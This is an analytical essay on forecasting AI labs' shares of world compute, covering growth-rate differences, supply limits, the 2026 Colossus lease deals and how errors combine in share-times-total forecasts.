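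*Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that for yearly growth factors, such as 3 for a tripling, the average rises by the variance divided by the average. Suppose two labs that together hold 20% of the world's compute quadruple it each year while everyone else triples theirs. The total grows by a factor of 3.2 in the first year. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (4 − 3)², or 0.16. Dividing that by 3.2 gives 0.05, so the total grows by a factor of 3.25 in the second year.

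The real differences in 2025 were larger. The five frontier labs' compute grew 4.2-fold, so if the total tripled, everyone else's grew about 2.65-fold. If both groups grew at the same rates in 2026, the total would grow 3.14-fold, but trends in sales and spending suggest about 2.5-fold. Growth of 2.5-fold would require the groups' own growth factors to fall by more than 0.6 on average, even though the total's would fall by only about 0.5, from 3.0 to 2.5.

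Fast growth leaves room for large differences in growth rates, which can change shares quickly. If the world's compute triples in a year and one actor's quadruples, that actor's share rises by a third. In a mature industry growing 3% a year, a firm growing 4% would need about 30 years to increase its share by as much.

### The headroom case

Epoch AI uses a similar example to show how long Anthropic and OpenAI could keep outgrowing the rest of the world. It starts their combined share at 20%, slightly above its estimate of 15–20% for the end of 2025, and assumes that their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would then double in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five years.

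This version takes the growth of the world total as given. A forecaster could instead assume that everyone else's compute triples and let the labs' growth raise the total. The table shows both versions.

| Year | Labs' share if the world triples | Growth of everyone else | Labs' share if everyone else triples | Growth of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.75 | 25% | 3.20 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.64 | 31% | 3.25 |
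| 3 | 47% | 2.45 | 37% | 3.31 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.10 | 44% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.28 | 51% | 3.44 |

If the world's total compute triples each year regardless of how much the labs buy, chip production sets the total, and the labs quadruple their own compute each year by outbidding other buyers. By the fifth year the labs take 95% of all new compute, and everyone else buys only about half as much as the year before. In the sixth year the labs can't quadruple again, because they would need more compute than the world has, and from then on they can grow no faster than the chip supply.

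If everyone else's compute keeps tripling, chip makers fill every order from the labs without delivering less to anyone. By the fifth year the world has 64% more compute than in the other version. The labs' compute can keep quadrupling, and the world's growth rate approaches theirs. Their share follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) derives for two types with constant growth rates. The share rises fastest near 50% and then levels off towards 100%.

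The labs' share in the fifth year depends on whose orders go unfilled, because the labs and everyone else together want 64% more compute than a world whose supply triples can provide. If suppliers serve the labs first, the labs have 84%. If suppliers cut every order by the same proportion each year, they have 51%. If suppliers must first honour long-term contracts with everyone else, the labs still have only 20%. Epoch AI warns that long-term contracts already cover much of the world's cloud compute, though the labs may be able to buy out some of them.

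The limited evidence for the next two years is closer to the version with fixed supply. In that version, the labs take 30% of new compute in the first year and 40% in the second, compared with 27% and 33% if everyone else triples. Patel estimated 30% for 2026 and 40–50% for 2027, though he was counting gigawatts. Memory makers have also sold out, so they can't easily respond to extra demand.

In both versions, the world's compute probably grows too fast. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the compute added each year can triple annually only if spending grows about 130% a year, far more than the recent 70%. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the labs still quadrupled theirs, their share would be 82% after three years and would reach 100% during the fourth.

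The labs may slow down before that. OpenAI may have 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would mean its power grew 2.5-fold a year. If its chips also did about 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, its compute would grow 3.2-fold a year. If world compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a 20% share would then take about three years to double.

Once the labs can no longer gain share, their compute can quadruple every year only if the world's total does too. Epoch AI calculates that spending would then have to more than double each year. At the usual improvement in price-performance, it would have to triple, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

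Small changes in the assumed growth rate also change the labs' share a great deal. If world compute triples each year, labs whose compute grows 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold have 43% of the total after five years, and labs whose compute grows 4.5-fold reach 100% in just under four years.

### Compute that changes hands

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 276,000 H100 equivalents both in November 2025 and when Anthropic announced the lease. The lease therefore changed who used the compute, but not the amount of compute or who owned it.

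The lease increased Anthropic's compute by 23% and cut SpaceXAI's by 45%, relative to what each used at the end of 2025. If 16 million H100e were operating worldwide, Anthropic's share rose from 7.4% to 9.2% and SpaceXAI's fell from 3.8% to 2.1%. The gain and the loss cancel in the weighted average, so no forecast of the world total could have revealed the change.

Past shares couldn't have revealed that SpaceX would rent its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Anthropic needed compute quickly. Demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products had surprised the company, according to The Information. Its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half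 of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX soon grew. In its prospectus, SpaceX described renting Anthropic about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. In an October filing, Anthropic put its payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars*. Google began renting about 110,000 chips from SpaceX in October for $920 million a month, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*.

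Prices give a rough idea of how much compute Anthropic will get. If the chips at Colossus 2 and those rented to Google each equal 2.5 H100e, Anthropic's first contract cost about $2,400 a month per H100e and Google's costs about $3,300. At those prices, $3.1 billion a month would rent 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.75 million H100e in late November. If all the rented compute comes from these two sites, SpaceX's own lab will have at most 0.5 million H100e left there, less than it used a year earlier. That would fit *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting out compute and has sidelined some of its own AI projects.

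These moves can also reverse quickly. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end Anthropic's two leases, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could lose the first by early April and the second by the end of May, before the long-term capacity meant to replace them arrives. Anyone forecasting for the end of 2027 therefore has to state whether they expect the leases to still be running.

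If a forecaster fits a trend to data from before and after a lease, the forecast will repeat that one-time shift in later years. With both companies' compute held at 2025 levels, the Colossus 1 lease raised the ratio of Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI's from 1.9 to 4.3. Treating that increase as a normal year's growth would give a ratio of almost 10 a year later, as if SpaceX were about to hand over most of its remaining compute. The forecaster should adjust the starting level to include the lease but exclude the lease when estimating the trend.

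Databases can also obscure when a site changed users. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in its entries for September 2024 and February 2025, when xAI was using the site. Anyone who built a history of user shares from that table would add 100,000 H100e to Anthropic's 2024 compute, increasing it by about half.

### How errors combine

A forecast made by multiplying a total by a share contains the errors of both. Suppose a forecaster knows the total within a factor of *a* and the share within a factor of *b*, at the same level of confidence. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the product is known within a factor of *f*, where

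*ln f = √((ln a)² + (ln b)² + 2ρ × ln a × ln b)*

and *ρ* is the correlation between the two errors. With a total known within a factor of 1.5 and a share within a factor of 2, the results are:

| Correlation | Error factor | Range for a forecast of 6 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3–11.0 million |
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.7–13.4 million |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.3–15.7 million |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0–18.0 million |

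Most of the uncertainty comes from the share. If the two errors are independent, learning the total exactly would lower the factor only from 2.2 to 2, while learning the share exactly would lower it to 1.5.

The correlation depends on why the total might be wrong. If the leading company wants more chips than expected and manufacturers make them, both the total and the leader's share will be higher than forecast. If other companies cause the surprise, the total will be higher but the leader's share will be lower. When the leader's and everyone else's errors are independent and not too large, the correlation is positive if

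*s × σ_L² > (1 − s) × σ_O²*

where *s* is the leader's share and *σ_L* and *σ_O* are the standard deviations of the logarithmic errors for the leader and everyone else. A leader with 20% makes the correlation positive only if its compute is more than twice as uncertain as everyone else's. With 50%, it only has to be more uncertain. As compute becomes more concentrated, then, treating the errors as independent becomes more likely to give ranges that are too narrow.

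If factory capacity limits the total, extra demand from the leader changes its share but not the total, so the errors in the two forecasts are closer to independent. A forecaster who assumes fixed supply when projecting shares should also assume it when calculating the range.

### When fixed shares are the better choice

Extending a trend can easily do more harm than good when there are only two past estimates to fit it to. Suppose an actor outgrows everyone else by a constant factor each year, and each estimate of its size relative to theirs has an independent error. On a logarithmic scale, let *d* be the yearly growth advantage and *σ* the standard deviation of the error. For a forecast *h* years ahead, the mean squared errors are

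*fixed share: σ² + h²d²*

*extended trend: σ² × (1 + 2h + 2h²)*

Forecasting with a fixed share ignores the growth advantage. Extrapolating the trend includes it, but also multiplies the errors in both past estimates. The trend is therefore more accurate than the fixed share only if *d* is larger than *σ* × √(2 + 2/*h*).

Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 implies a *σ* of about 0.17. With two estimates of that quality a year apart, the trend wins only when the actor's growth advantage exceeds these values:

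| Forecast horizon | Growth advantage needed, per year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.72 |
| 6 months | 1.52 |
| 1 year | 1.41 |
| 3 years | 1.32 |
| 5 years | 1.30 |

If everyone else triples in the headroom case, the labs' advantage is 4/3, or about 1.33. Fixed shares would then be more accurate for forecasts up to about 2.4 years ahead, even though the trend is real and constant. OpenAI's share rose by a factor of about 1.5 in 2025, only slightly more than the one-year threshold.

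Some of the table's assumptions favour trends and others count against them. OpenAI's estimates for different years share some errors, such as uncertainty about what kind of power it reported, and these partly cancel in a trend. But real growth advantages change from year to year, which makes trends less reliable. A third yearly estimate of the same quality would make them more reliable, lowering the threshold for a one-year forecast from 1.41 to 1.23.

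Another advantage of fixed shares is that a forecaster can't tune them to fit the past. Someone who tries several trend models on only three year-ends of data and keeps the best fit will probably have fitted noise.

Assuming a fixed share also works better for large groups than for single companies, because shifts of compute between members don't change the group's total. The Colossus 1 lease greatly changed SpaceXAI's share but left the combined share of the five frontier labs unchanged. A forecast that held the five hyperscalers' combined share at its early-2024 level came within 11% of their combined compute at the end of 2025.

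### Repairs and what they cost

Log-ratio forecasts assume constant growth advantages, so in the headroom case they give the labs 51% after five years. If the forecaster applies that share to a world total that triples each year, the labs' compute grows only 3.6-fold a year on average and everyone else's 2.7-fold, because scaling the two groups to fit the total slows both. A constant advantage also eventually pushes the labs' share toward 100%, which the forecaster can prevent by letting the advantage shrink over time. If the logarithm of the advantage halves each year, the labs' share levels off at about 31%. But there is little past data for estimating how fast the advantage should shrink.

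A supply cap limits how much of each year's new compute an actor can buy. Suppose the world's compute triples each year and the two labs can take at most half of what is added. Their compute quadruples each year for two years, reaches the cap in the third, and makes up 49% of the world total after five, compared with 84% without the cap. A cap prevents impossible forecasts and is easy to explain, but the forecaster must choose the limit by judgement, and in the long run the labs' share approaches that limit.

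Forecasters can use scenarios to account for events that trends don't capture. For SpaceX, they could make one forecast in which Anthropic and Google keep their leases through 2027 and another in which they give up the chips in the spring. But three yes-or-no questions already produce eight forecasts, and a reader can't combine them into one without probabilities.

Joint simulation adds the probabilities. For each of thousands of simulated futures, the computer:

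1. draws the growth in each actor's demand, with some of it common to all actors;
2. draws the growth in chip supply;
3. divides the chips by a stated rule if demand exceeds supply;
4. adds or ends leases at random dates;
5. calculates every share from the resulting amounts.

The shares always sum to 1, and the simulation builds in the link between the leader's demand and the total, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess *ρ* separately. The forecaster must instead guess many other things, including how strongly the companies' demand moves together. The rule for dividing scarce chips matters most over long horizons, as the range from 20% to 84% in the headroom case shows. Thousands of simulated futures can make the result look more certain than those guesses justify.

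The simplest fix is to re-estimate shares often, so that errors in the growth rate have less time to build up. With a growth advantage of 4/3, the true share rises 10% above a fixed one in roughly four months. The total's growth rate also needs checking. Between January and October 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth in additions fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, partly because the two estimates cover different periods. Over two years, that difference changes projected annual additions by a factor of 1.7.

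Re-estimation takes work, and a forecaster who reacts to every new figure will follow noise as well as real changes. Re-estimation also makes accuracy harder to judge, because researchers revise past estimates along with current ones. To test an old forecast fairly, the forecaster has to save the data as they stood on the day of the forecast.
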